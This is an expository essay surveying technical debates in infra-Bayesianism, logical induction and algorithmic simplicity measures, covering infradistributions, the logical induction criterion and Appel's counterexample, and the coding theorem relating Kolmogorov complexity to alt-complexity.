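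An infradistribution is a completed set that meets a few more conditions, which exclude sets instead of merging them. Its minimal points must be a-measures, its worst-case values must be uniformly continuous in f, and the constant functions 0 and 1 must have values 0 and 1. If a set fails only this last condition, subtracting the same amount from every b and then rescaling usually repairs it. In the coin example after heads, the constant 0 is worth 0.25 and the constant 1 is worth 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 leaves Copy with mass 1 and b = 0.5, and Reverse heads with mass 1 and b = 0. "Tails" is now worth 0.5 and "heads" 0, so their order is unchanged. The repair fails if the two constants have the same value, which happens when the agent's worst case no longer depends on anything it does.

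### The same belief as a function

Completed sets can also be described as functionals, a description Kosoy told Filan she finds more elegant. A functional is a rule h that assigns a number h(f) to each function f. A probability distribution can be defined as the functional that gives each function its expected value. This functional is linear, so the value of an average of two functions is the average of their values. An infradistribution corresponds to a functional that is concave but not necessarily linear, so the value of the average is at least the average of the values. The functional must also be monotone (raising f never lowers h(f)), uniformly continuous, and normalised as before.

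For the set containing P and Q, the whole rule fits on one line:

h(f) = 0.3 × (the higher of f's two utilities) + 0.7 × (the lower).

A bet that pays 1 on x is worth 0.3, and so is a bet that pays 1 on y. Combining half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain and is worth 0.5. Economists use functionals like this to model caution because hedging increases the value.

Kosoy and Appel prove that every infradistribution gives such a functional, and that every such functional h comes from exactly one infradistribution, the set of all (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. They call this correspondence Legendre-Fenchel duality, after a standard construction in convex analysis.

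Starting from functionals makes much of the previous construction unnecessary. Two sets behave alike exactly when they have the same functional, so there is no need to choose one set to represent all those that behave alike. In the interview, Kosoy described closing the sets under sa-measures as "really just a technical thing". The sets remain useful because some operations are easier on them.

| Operation | On functionals | On sets |
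|---|---|---|
| Average several beliefs with a prior | average their values | pick a point from each set and average the points, in every possible way |
| Rename outcomes using a function g | take the value of f after applying g | move the masses along g, keep b, and complete the set again |
| Let Murphy choose y after x is known | use one functional inside another | choose a response for every x, subject to technical conditions, then combine |
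| Allow either of two beliefs | take the lower value | take the union and complete it |
| Require both beliefs | search all pairs of functions whose weighted average stays below f | take the intersection |

The first three operations are easier to work with as operations on functionals. For example, Appel shows in a couple of lines that it makes no difference whether one averages beliefs before or after renaming outcomes, and he says that a proof with sets would have meant checking every condition separately. Requiring both beliefs is easier with sets, which also make it obvious that the result may not exist, since two contradictory certainties have no member in common. When Appel defines a new operation on sets, he often checks only that the result's values agree with the functional, and not that the result is in canonical form, because completing it afterwards doesn't change those values.

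A third definition, older than both, comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1993 described an agent's beliefs by how it ranks its possible acts. Each act corresponds to a plan to follow that act if an event happens and otherwise do something fixed that is the same in every plan. After the event, the agent ranks the acts as it previously ranked the plans. In the coin example, the agent ranked "always tails" above "heads on heads, tails on tails", so once the coin lands heads, it ranks "tails" above "heads". Normalisation is unnecessary because shifting and rescaling values never changes a ranking. Kosoy has acknowledged that this rule is equivalent to hers, and says that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining imprecise probability with the theory of learning by trial and error.

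This overlap is better evidence for the concept than the agreement among Garrabrant's eight definitions. Kosoy had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began, and she and Appel found much of the related mathematics after working out their own. But both pairs of researchers assumed that the agent plans for the worst case, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption.

### Choosing what to add

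A reader of the original posts asked why Kosoy and Appel had introduced sa-measures at all, since they went on to require that minimal points be a-measures. Appel answered, as R illustrates, that adding an sa-measure to one a-measure can produce another that adding an a-measure could not, so they needed the larger class to add every harmless point. He also recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their minds about three times on which completion to use, as new results kept giving them reasons to prefer a different one.

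They could keep changing their minds about the completion because the right one depends on which functions f the theory allows. A point is harmless to add if no allowed f gives it a negative value, so allowing more functions leaves fewer harmless points.

| Permitted utilities | What one may add |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | any sa-measure |
| any bounded utilities of at least 0 | any a-measure |
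| any bounded utilities | only extra b |

Adding R leaves the worst case unchanged only in the first row. If f is 2 at x and 1 at y, P gives 1.3, Q gives 1.7 and R gives 1.2, so adding R lowers the worst case from 1.3 to 1.2. "Secretly equivalent" therefore always means equivalent for a stated range of utilities. The equivalence also depends on judging by the worst case. One commenter suggested studying Leonid Hurwicz's decision rule, which also gives weight to the best case. Upper completion would not work under that rule, because it adds points with arbitrarily large b, which make the best case unbounded.

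In the follow-up work, Appel moved to the last row, though he listed drawbacks. The values of other functions are irrelevant to a theory about utilities between 0 and 1, yet beliefs that differ only in those values now count as different. Normalisation also becomes more arbitrary. With utilities between 0 and 1, the constants 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible functions, but if any bounded function is allowed, there is no particular reason to fix the value of 1 rather than, say, −1. The benefits were that he no longer needed negative mass, finding a minimal point became trivial (he could lower b until the point was about to leave the set), and combining beliefs and measuring distances between them worked much better. He said that he had spent a month trying to get the same results with the original range before giving up. Most of these reasons concern elegance, in the sense of simple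 proofs, and none is a claim that agents really face unbounded utilities.

Kosoy and Appel also revised their topology, which determines when a sequence of beliefs converges. In the topology they first chose, being certain that a quantity is 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 and so on converges to being certain that it is 1. Under the main alternative, total variation distance, these beliefs never get any closer to certainty that it is 1. The first topology suits learning because two environments that behave alike for a very long time before diverging count as close. The two topologies agree if there are only finitely many outcomes.

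Appel later replaced the topology he had first defined for infradistributions. He wrote that the old theorems were correct but weren't about the right thing, and that continuity considerations alone lead to two "objectively correct" topologies. With the new definition, a list of technical conditions on functions that map outcomes to infradistributions reduces to continuity. This is an argument from elegance, but the search for a tidier definition also led to the correction of a mistake. For some infinite spaces, the duality between sets and functionals had been subtly wrong because the space of functions needed a different topology too.

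### How general the beliefs should be

In a crisp infradistribution, every minimal point has total mass 1 and b = 0, so it amounts to a credal set. In a cohomogeneous one, the total mass and b add up to 1 at every minimal point, so you can read b as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives utility 1. For example, R describes a 0.5 chance that the experiment never starts, a 0.2 chance of x and a 0.3 chance of y.

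Appel argues for the cohomogeneous kind on the grounds that it fits the more sensible way to update. Suppose one distribution gave the observed event a probability of 0.9, another gave it 0.1, and the agent now expects a utility of 0.5 under either. If the agent counts branches that didn't happen as worth 0, the distributions contribute 0.45 and 0.05, so the worst case comes from the one that predicted badly. If it counts those branches as worth 1, the distributions contribute 0.55 and 0.95, so the worst case comes from the one that predicted well. Counting them as worth 1 is more sensible for an agent that no longer cares about those branches, and this update keeps a cohomogeneous belief cohomogeneous.

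Kosoy has said it isn't clear which kind the theory needs. The cohomogeneous kind works better in her extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Her results on learning instead favor affine infradistributions, which are even more restricted than crisp ones because their sets must be defined by linear equations alone. The set for Ellsberg's urn qualifies, since it is defined by the equation r = 1/3, but the set between P and Q doesn't. She has also doubted that a good update rule is essential, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice. This weakens the original case for a-measures, since credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance.

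Explanations of the theory have also favoured the simpler objects. One reader, after several failed attempts at the original posts, guessed that the theory came down to keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding those that observation ruled out, and choosing by worst-case expected value. The reader correctly suspected that this left something out. It omits the masses and b terms, which keep an agent's choices consistent with its plan after it updates. Diffractor and Vanessa now advise beginners against their own introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they hadn't written it with teaching in mind. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. Its third and fourth parts use only credal sets, in the third part explicitly "for mathematical simplicity".

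The fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, goes beyond credal sets and uses a new canonical form. It measures loss instead of utility, so the worst case is a maximum. It replaces a-measures with contributions, which give each outcome a non-negative mass, with a total of at most 1. Reducing a contribution's masses cannot increase its expected loss, so adding all such smaller contributions to a set leaves the maximum unchanged. The canonical form, called a supracontribution, is a closed, convex set that contains 0 and all these smaller contributions.

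The new form makes R easy to explain without adding a negative measure. Q has masses 0.7 and 0.3, and R has 0.2 and 0.3, so R is Q with a mass of 0.5 removed at x. The missing mass is R's b. But supracontributions cover only the cohomogeneous beliefs, so the normalised belief in the coin example, where Copy has mass 1 and b = 0.5, has no counterpart. The teaching version is easier to present partly because it leaves out the updates that first motivated the b term.

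### What does an infradistribution claim about the world?

A credal set represents the claim that the true distribution is one of its members, which could be true or false. A reader who had written a summary of the theory doubted that a general infradistribution represents any comparable claim. Kosoy had given an example with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and a set generated by two points, one with mass 3 at outcome 0 and the other with mass 1 at outcome 1. An agent starts with half a dollar and can bet at even odds. If it bets z dollars on outcome 1, the first point gives 3 × (0.5 − z) and the second gives 0.5 + z. The agent maximises the lower of the two, so it bets 0.25 dollars, where both equal 0.75. With a credal set, betting everything or nothing is always optimal. The reader replied that Kosoy seemed to be finding a set to rationalise the agent's behaviour, when the facts of the situation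 should determine the set and the behaviour should follow from it.

Kosoy answered that with a credal set, the agent is guaranteed a lower bound on its expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and has no guarantee otherwise. With a general infradistribution, the bound varies with the true distribution. She suggested thinking of an infradistribution as a fuzzy property, which distributions can have to different degrees, and said that the degree can be defined exactly for some kinds of infradistribution, including cohomogeneous ones.

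*Formalizing Newcombian problems* gives such a definition. A distribution's membership in a supracontribution is the largest fraction p such that the distribution scaled by p still belongs to it. Suppose the supracontribution is built from P and Q, and the true distribution gives x probability 0.9, outside the original range. Scaling it by 7/9 reduces the mass at x to 0.7, which Q allows, so its membership is 7/9. The agent's expected loss is then at most 9/7 times the worst case it planned for. For example, if the loss is 1 at x and 0 at y, the agent plans for an expected loss of 0.7 and the true expected loss is 0.9, which equals the bound.

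This gives partial membership a definite meaning, and it shows that even a credal set supports weaker guarantees about distributions outside it. It doesn't specify which facts should lead an agent to put a mass of 3 on an outcome instead of 2. In reply to a related worry, Appel said that the agent doesn't have to settle on one set. In the reader's example, another agent produces every second bit and seems slightly more likely to choose 1. One hypothesis can treat those bits as wholly unpredictable while another predicts some of them, and a sensible policy is to bet on them occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing. Experience then largely determines which set the agent relies on, but someone still has to decide which sets to put in the prior.

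## Logical induction: which version of the no-exploitation criterion to adopt

Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't fully describe their world. An agent can also have a complete description of something but lack the time to work out its consequences. The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but someone who hasn't done the calculation might reasonably put the chance at 10 per cent. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a criterion for when such probabilities are reasonable. Within two years Appel showed that the beliefs a reasoner ends up with under this criterion don't themselves meet it, which led to a discussion of whether the criterion should be weaker, or stronger in a different way.

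### Probabilities as prices

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digits of π. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so if a given digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain that the digit is a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore start from a betting market, which they build from these parts.

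- **Deductive process:** a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, one set per day, each containing the one before. For example, day n's set could hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **Market:** a computable sequence of price lists, one per day, giving every sentence a price from $0 to $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
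- **Trader:** a sequence of strategies, one per day. A strategy sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's.
- **Possible world:** an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. It may contain deeper contradictions that nobody has found yet.

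A trader's net worth in a possible world is its cash plus the value its shares have there. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world possible on that day, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is a logical inductor over the deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its strategy for day n can be produced in time polynomial in n.

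Suppose a market sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50, and in some possible worlds its shares are worth nothing. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every possible world, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

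Traders can also profit from sentences that the process never proves or refutes. Suppose it proves "φ or ψ" but never settles either part. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every possible world. The definition also counts gains that exist in only one possible world, even if no proof ever shows whether that world is the actual one, and Appel's result depends on this.

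Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, though their algorithm is far too slow to use. They derive many desirable behaviours from the criterion. For instance, if a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often long before the deductive process proves them. And if no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

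This breadth comes partly from how Garrabrant found the criterion. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls pursuing two goals separately: correct frequencies for sentences that look random, and consistent beliefs in the limit. Walking to work in February 2016, he noticed that whenever a market fails at either goal, some gambler with finite starting wealth can win without limit against it. So he chose the criterion because it fit the intended behaviour, and he and his colleagues then spent six months cleaning up the theory.

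### The choices inside the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues say they limited traders to polynomial time because it has closure properties "that are convenient for our purposes". A stricter limit would give inductors that run faster but are less capable, and a looser limit would do the opposite. The method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time, though the resulting market would lose some of the properties they prove.

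The paper's stronger reason for requiring continuity involves sentences about the market's own prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents χ is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader buys at every price below 50 cents and sells at every other price, it trades at every price, and the market can't settle. A continuous trader can't jump from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. One can think of it as seeing prices with limited precision. According to Garrabrant's history, Jessica Taylor was the first to suggest using continuity here. The paper argues that something like continuity is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about its own prices, but leaves the exact form open.

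In *Market Logic I*, Abram Demski, who had worked on the problem with Garrabrant since 2013, points out another choice, which is to assume that possible worlds obey classical logic. Under this assumption, a share in a sentence and a share in its negation are always worth $1 together, so a trader can exploit any market that keeps pricing the pair at 90 cents. The prices come to obey the laws of probability because of this assumption, so Demski thinks they provide no independent support for those laws. Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version the two prices need not add up to $1, but conditioning on the missing assumption restores ordinary probabilities.

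The criterion restricts prices without specifying how to calculate them, whereas the paper's algorithm calculates them by simulating a market. John Wentworth showed in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that any prices that meet the criterion, however they were calculated, are also the prices of some market in which every efficient trader takes part. To build that market, he adds one more trader that takes the other side of every order. If the others want ten shares, it sells them ten, so the orders balance at the original prices. The criterion prevents the others from winning without limit, so the extra trader needs only a finite budget.

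### Why the final beliefs fail the criterion

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution over the worlds that the theory allows. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, which was out by April 2018, Appel proved that an agent that held these limiting prices from the first day would not be a logical inductor, although one might expect it to do at least as well as an agent that had to learn them.

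The final beliefs fail trivially, because a market has to be computable and no program can compute them. But exploitation is defined for any sequence of prices, computable or not, and Appel showed that a trader can exploit the final beliefs.

The trader bets on an endless list of yes-or-no questions that the theory never settles and whose answers don't constrain one another. There are 2ᵐ ways to answer the first m questions, and exactly one is right, so their prices add up to $1 and the cheapest costs at most 1/2ᵐ dollars. The trader works through all these combinations one a day, starting with the two answers to the first question, then the four answers to the first two, and so on. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and spends $1 on today's combination, but it buys at most 2ᵐ shares, which keeps the strategy continuous. The table shows what happens when it reaches the cheapest combination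 of each length.

| Questions answered | Combinations | Cheapest costs at most | Shares bought | Net worth if that combination is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 cents | 2 | at least $1 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 cents | 4 | at least $3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5 cents | 8 | at least $7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1 cents | 1,024 | at least $1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 0.0001 cents | 1,048,576 | at least $1,048,575 |

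Because prices never change, each sale returns what the trader paid, and the trader never has more than $1 at risk. It has tried every combination of answers to the first ten questions by day 2,046. No proof ever rules out the cheapest combination, so all the gains in the last column count, and they have no upper limit.

The gains can even occur in a single world. We can construct such a world by taking the cheaper answer to the first question, then repeatedly adding whichever next answer makes the combination cheapest. The combination's price at least halves each time, so in the world where all those answers are right, the trader's net worth reaches higher and higher peaks, although it is −$1 on most days in between.

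This strategy relies on prices staying constant. In an actual logical inductor they change, so shares bought for $1 might sell for only 60 cents the next day, and such losses can add up without bound. Appel described the criterion as restricting the "dance of the traders" on the way to the limit rather than the limit itself.

Appel built his questions from claims that stronger and stronger theories are consistent. A reader pointed out that some of these claims imply others, so not every combination of answers is possible. Using self-referential sentences that don't imply one another fixes the example.

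### Two ways to weaken it

Appel took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong. He distinguished two demands within it. The first forbids arbitrage, meaning trades that gain in every possible world. The second forbids prices so low that a trader could make unlimited gains in some possible world. Only the second demand excludes the constant beliefs.

The second demand is useful elsewhere, though. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trader to prove that a logical inductor's price for a sentence never approaches zero unless the theory refutes that sentence. If the price did approach zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving its limit each time. It could accumulate any number of shares in a sentence that might be true while spending at most $1. A good replacement would therefore have to stop this trader while allowing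 Appel's.

One of the two criteria Appel proposed ignores gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero, under some suitable measure. He argued that it may be unreasonable to demand protection in a world like the one where his trader gets rich, because no program can list that world's answers. If a program could, a logical inductor would have kept the price of every combination along the way above some fixed positive amount.

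The other candidate requires net worth to tend to infinity, so temporary peaks don't count. The same reader sketched an argument that this doesn't help. A trader can spend 50 cents on a sentence that costs at most 50 cents, then 25 cents on a longer conjunction that costs at most 25 cents, and so on. It gets at least one share each time and spends $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, its net worth keeps climbing and never falls back. The reader left out the seemingly routine details of making the strategy continuous.

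### Demski's universal version

One forum commenter gave up on logical induction because of Appel's result. Demski found the result "puzzling but far from damning". He guessed that it bothers people because they expect updating to lead towards a state of maximal knowledge. He pointed out that logical inductors fit this idea in another way, since they come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones.

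He also described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that the constant beliefs do meet. He didn't define it, but he explained how it relates to a change he considers more important. The original criterion applies to one sequence of prices relative to one deductive process. Demski's universal version applies to a method that computes each day's prices from everything the deductive process has produced so far, and the method must meet the criterion for any deductive process. Making the weak criterion universal in the same way gives four versions in total.

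| Criterion | For one deductive process | For every deductive process |
|---|---|---|
| Original | excludes the constant beliefs | admits a certain class of methods |
| Weak | admits the constant beliefs | admits the same class of methods |

The bottom right cell corresponds to the theorem Demski reported. If a method meets the weak criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original criterion, even if the method isn't computable.

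Constant beliefs are ruled out because beliefs that suit one deductive process can be exploited under another. Suppose two processes agree for 99 days, and then one proves a sentence q and the other refutes it. The final beliefs for the first process price q at $1. If an agent holds those beliefs from the start and faces the second process, a trader can sell it one share of q a day for $1. From day 100 those shares are worthless in every possible world, so the trader's profit is certain and grows by $1 a day. As Demski put it, beliefs tailored to one process replace induction with foreknowledge. The theorem has to cover every method, so this example about constant beliefs doesn't prove it.

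Demski stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. He agreed that he should write it up, but when a reader later asked whether he had, he said he hadn't yet. No published proof seems to have appeared by December 2026. His report is credible because he worked on the problem, but no one else can check it until the weak criterion has a public definition.

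Demski thinks the paper's focus on the single-process criterion was a mistake, because logical induction is "really only interesting because it's universal". Adopting the universal criterion would have required little change to the paper, since its algorithm already accepts any deductive process as input. However, the single-process criterion is better for proving theorems because it assumes less. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their list of properties for any market that meets the criterion for one process, so the properties hold for universal inductors and also for markets that meet it for only some processes.

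Demski was less sure whether the paper should also have used the weak criterion. His test was that a broader criterion is better unless the stricter one secures something one intuitively wants, and he could see no intuitive reason to prefer the original. For a single process, this favours the weak criterion, provided that it keeps the useful properties, such as not dismissing sentences that might be true. If the theorem is right, the stricter universal version excludes nothing extra, so the test gives no reason to prefer either universal version. The choice between them could then rest on which makes proofs shorter. The two criteria would become equivalent because more is required of the methods being assessed, unlike the two definitions of "prime", which stopped being equivalent when mathematicians enlarged the domain.

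Garrabrant had already used "universal" in a different sense. In *Universal Inductors*, he described a sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that is a logical inductor for a deductive process that proves nothing. To get a logical inductor for any other process, one matches its sentences to bits and conditions on what it has proved. The same sequence can therefore be used for Peano arithmetic or set theory without running a new market for each. Garrabrant stated these claims without proof. He chose this formulation because he wanted to build an updateless decision theory for agents uncertain about logic, and his universal inductors have well-defined conditional probabilities on every day as well as in the limit.

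None of these versions answers a complaint about speed, because their guarantees concern the long run and include no useful bound on how long that is. In the discussion of *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper*, the critic compared the algorithm to a program that writes out every string in arbitrary order, and argued that if a faster version worked well, it wouldn't be because it met the criterion. A defender replied that simple traders should be more useful than complicated ones. That may be true, but the criterion treats all efficient traders alike, so a preference for simple ones would have to be added.

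### Logical induction or Garrabrant induction

People also disagree about what to call the theory. Peter (2016) used "Garrabrant induction" as early as 14 September 2016 in *Logical Induction*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog. The forum's tag page uses the paper's name, *Logical Induction*, but the introduction at the top of its list, written by Mark Xu in 2021, uses "Garrabrant induction".

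Xu used "logical induction" for the task of managing uncertainty about logic properly, and "Garrabrant induction" for one solution to it. He compared it with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting observations, and noted that Solomonoff's algorithm is uncomputable while Garrabrant's is computable. A commenter found this contrast misleading, because limiting the programs in Solomonoff's method makes it computable, and removing the limit on traders makes Garrabrant's uncomputable. The commenter also wanted Xu to mention defensive forecasting, an earlier theory.

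Xu's usage has the advantage of leaving room for a better solution to the same task. "Logical" is also too narrow for what the paper describes, since Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences could be about the pixels of a webcam image instead of arithmetic. But if Demski is right that the paper picked the wrong version of its own criterion, "Garrabrant induction" is ambiguous too.

### Are traders theories?

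The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating traders as something like scientific theories, and a trader's wealth as something like a theory's degree of truth. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, which has to assign a probability to everything that might happen, a trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest, just as a theory of tides doesn't cover genetics. Many traders can also be right at once, whereas Bayesian hypotheses compete for shares of a total probability of 1. New traders keep joining the market, much as scientists keep thinking of new theories.

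Ngo listed several problems with his own proposal. Traders earn money only on new bets, while scientists give a theory some credit for explaining what they already knew. Some traders have no view of the world, such as one that buys "A or B" whenever it is cheaper than A. And if a theory splits its wealth among ten slight variations of itself, each has a tenth of the money but is about as true as the original.

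A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that a trader's wealth in the paper's algorithm has little connection to its record of success. The traders' budgets are arbitrary, any computable way of listing the traders will do, and the algorithm never drops a trader for losing. Wentworth's theorem suggests that the problem extends beyond this algorithm. It allows the same prices to come from markets with different budgets and a different extra trader, so the prices don't determine which traders are rich. The criterion constrains only prices, so anyone who wants wealth to measure truth would have to add rules about budgets to the definition.

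## Simplicity: the shortest program or the weight of all programs

Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor that Xu compared with logical induction, weighs every computable explanation of a stream of observations and gives simpler explanations more weight. Anyone who defines it has to decide what "simple" means. The usual measure of complexity counts only the shortest program that produces a thing, while a rival measure adds up the weights of all the programs that produce it. The two measures never differ by more than a constant for finite strings, but this is not true for everything a program can produce. When the measures were compared on the forum LessWrong in 2022, several participants believed that the constant bound always held.

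### Two ways to measure complexity

Take a programming language whose programs are strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this a bad definition and proposed another, which he named alt-complexity. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) and adds up the weights of all the programs p that compute f:

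W(f) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

alt-complexity of f = −log₂ W(f).

W(f) is the probability of producing a program for f by tossing a coin for each bit. If f has only one program, the two measures are equal. Each additional program lowers the alt-complexity, and this can change which of two functions counts as simpler.

| Function | Its programs | Kolmogorov complexity | Total weight | Alt-complexity |
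|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | one of 10 bits | 10 bits | 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 bits |
| g | 64 of 15 bits | 15 bits | 64 × 2⁻¹⁵ = 2⁻⁹ | 9 bits |

A reader objected that the sum might be infinite. Suppose a program of N bits still computes f no matter what bits follow it. Then 2 programs of N + 1 bits also compute f, as do 4 of N + 2 bits and so on, and each length adds another 2^(−N) to the sum. Soares replied that this counts one program many times. The usual remedy is a prefix-free language, in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

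### Arbitrary choices and the laws of physics

Soares's motivating example was a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The programmer has to pick an origin and a direction for each axis. This makes the program longer but doesn't make the scene more complicated, because other choices would have worked just as well. Suppose the choice takes k bits, the rest of the program takes n bits, and all 2^k choices work. The shortest program has n + k bits, but the total weight is 2^k × 2^(−n−k) = 2^(−n), so the alt-complexity is only n.

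He found the formula by looking for a way to combine lengths that made two 17-bit programs exactly as good as one 16-bit program. He noticed afterwards that he had reinvented the weights used in Solomonoff induction, along with a special case of cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly a forecaster's probabilities match what happens. He took this as evidence that the formula was elegant. One commenter made the same argument in terms of probability theory, saying that adding up the weights of all programs with the same meaning is a standard operation, while no equally natural operation keeps only the heaviest one.

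Soares also pointed out that Solomonoff induction doesn't simply favour the hypothesis with the shortest program. If one 4-bit program predicts that the next bit is 0 and three 5-bit programs predict 1, the total weight is 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 60 per cent.

Soares's other argument came from physics. Physicists can't describe a system without making arbitrary choices, such as where to put the origin and what to treat as being at rest. Gauge theories involve far more of these choices. For a charged quantum particle, physicists can choose an angle, called a phase, separately at every point in space and time, and the predictions stay the same as long as they adjust the electromagnetic potentials to match. A program that simulates physics using one set of these choices is therefore one of an enormous number of equally good programs. Soares argued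 that if Occam's razor is right and the world is simple, this redundancy is evidence that alt-complexity is the better measure of simplicity. He warned more than once that his grasp of gauge theory was tenuous.

Soares expected the objection that a program could avoid such choices, for instance by giving the particles' positions relative to one another. He replied that it would still have to list the particles in some order. But a program can avoid that choice too. Ten particles can be listed in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so specifying one order takes about 22 bits. A program can save those bits by numbering all the possible sets of ten positions and stating the number of the right set. It then needs a routine for numbering sets, but the routine's length doesn't depend on where the particles are. Many of the replies to Soares relied on a theorem that gives a similar result for every finite string.

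### The coding theorem

Specialists already knew the second measure. One commenter had learned about it in 2014 in a class taught by Marcus Hutter, a leading figure in algorithmic information theory, and had always called it the Solomonoff prior. A later reviewer agreed with Soares's point but was frustrated that he had presented a well-understood fact as a correction to the field. A commenter called interstice added that the gap between the measures is bounded. *The Algorithmic Regulator* gives the theorem in the form

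−log₂ W(x) = K(x) ± a constant,

for every finite string x, where the constant depends on the programming language and not on x (*The Algorithmic Regulator* dates from 2025, but Leonid Levin proved the result in 1974). A string with many long programs must therefore have a fairly short one as well, a connection that *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes as "miraculous".

Half of the proof is immediate. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so the alt-complexity can't be greater than K(x). The other half has to produce a short program for x even if all its known programs are long. Leon Lang (2025), in *The Coding Theorem*, does this with a procedure that hands out codewords:

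1. Run all programs in parallel, one step at a time, so that those that never finish don't hold up the rest.
2. Whenever a program halts with output x, add its weight to a running total for x.
3. When that total first reaches 2^(−k) for some whole number k, give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits.

For a string with 64 programs of 15 bits, the codewords get shorter as more of the programs halt.

| Programs that have halted | Running total | Length of new codeword |
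|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 16 bits |
| 2 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 15 bits |
| 8 | 2⁻¹² | 13 bits |
| 64 | 2⁻⁹ | 10 bits |

There are always enough codewords. The codewords for x all have different lengths, so their weights add up to at most W(x), and the weights of all strings add up to at most 1. Lang shows that a total of at most 1 is enough to keep assigning codewords of the required lengths, none of them the beginning of another, without knowing which lengths will come next.

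A single program, c bits long, can turn any codeword back into its string by rerunning the procedure until it assigns that codeword. The program and a codeword for x therefore describe x. The last codeword for x is at most 2 bits longer than the alt-complexity, so K(x) is at most the alt-complexity plus 2 + c. In the example, x has a description of 10 + c bits, so if its shortest program has 15 bits, c must be at least 5.

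The result requires a prefix-free language, and without one it holds only up to a logarithmic error. It also requires unlimited time, because the procedure runs every program. Hu, Lu and Oliveira report similar theorems in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* for several measures that limit running time and let programs use randomness, but they treat the classical measures, which don't allow randomness, as a harder case.

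Soares accepted the theorem and added notes to his post. He had conjectured that much of the awkwardness of algorithmic information theory came from using the wrong measure, and he now doubted that the difference between the measures explained as much of it. He kept his argument from physics, writing that even if the constant were 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could have up to 1,024 times the weight of the best short one, and that our laws of physics look like a case where the cluster is much heavier.

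The constant may be much larger than that. Another commenter thought that for sensible programming languages the ratio could exceed 10¹⁰⁰, which requires a constant of only 333 bits, or 42 bytes of code. But a loose bound doesn't show that the gap is large in our world. In their exchange about gauges, interstice and Soares sketched the theorem's short program, which would run physics under all gauges at once, sort the results into clusters that behave alike, and name one cluster. Nobody knows how long that program is, so the argument from physics rests on a comparison that no one has made. Physicists write their laws with gauges because this is convenient for people, which is poor evidence about the shortest program for the same physics.

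### Sequences and functions

Interstice then withdrew part of the reply, having realised that the theorem covers finite strings, while Soares was mainly thinking of predictions about sequences that may never end. Those predictions require a different kind of machine, called a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and can't erase anything. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine, which can imitate all the others, begins with x when its input comes from coin tosses. Since the machine may stop writing after x, M(x) can be greater than the sum of M(x followed by 0) and M(x followed by 1). A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure.

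The natural counterpart of K(x) is the length of the shortest input that makes the output begin with x. Researchers had conjectured that this length differs from −log₂ M(x) by at most a constant, but Gács (1983) disproved the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability*. His proof uses a game in which one player, User, keeps requesting more memory space for various items, and the other, Server, has to allocate it in a memory that can't be rewritten. Part of each item's space must be in one piece, so that it has a short address.

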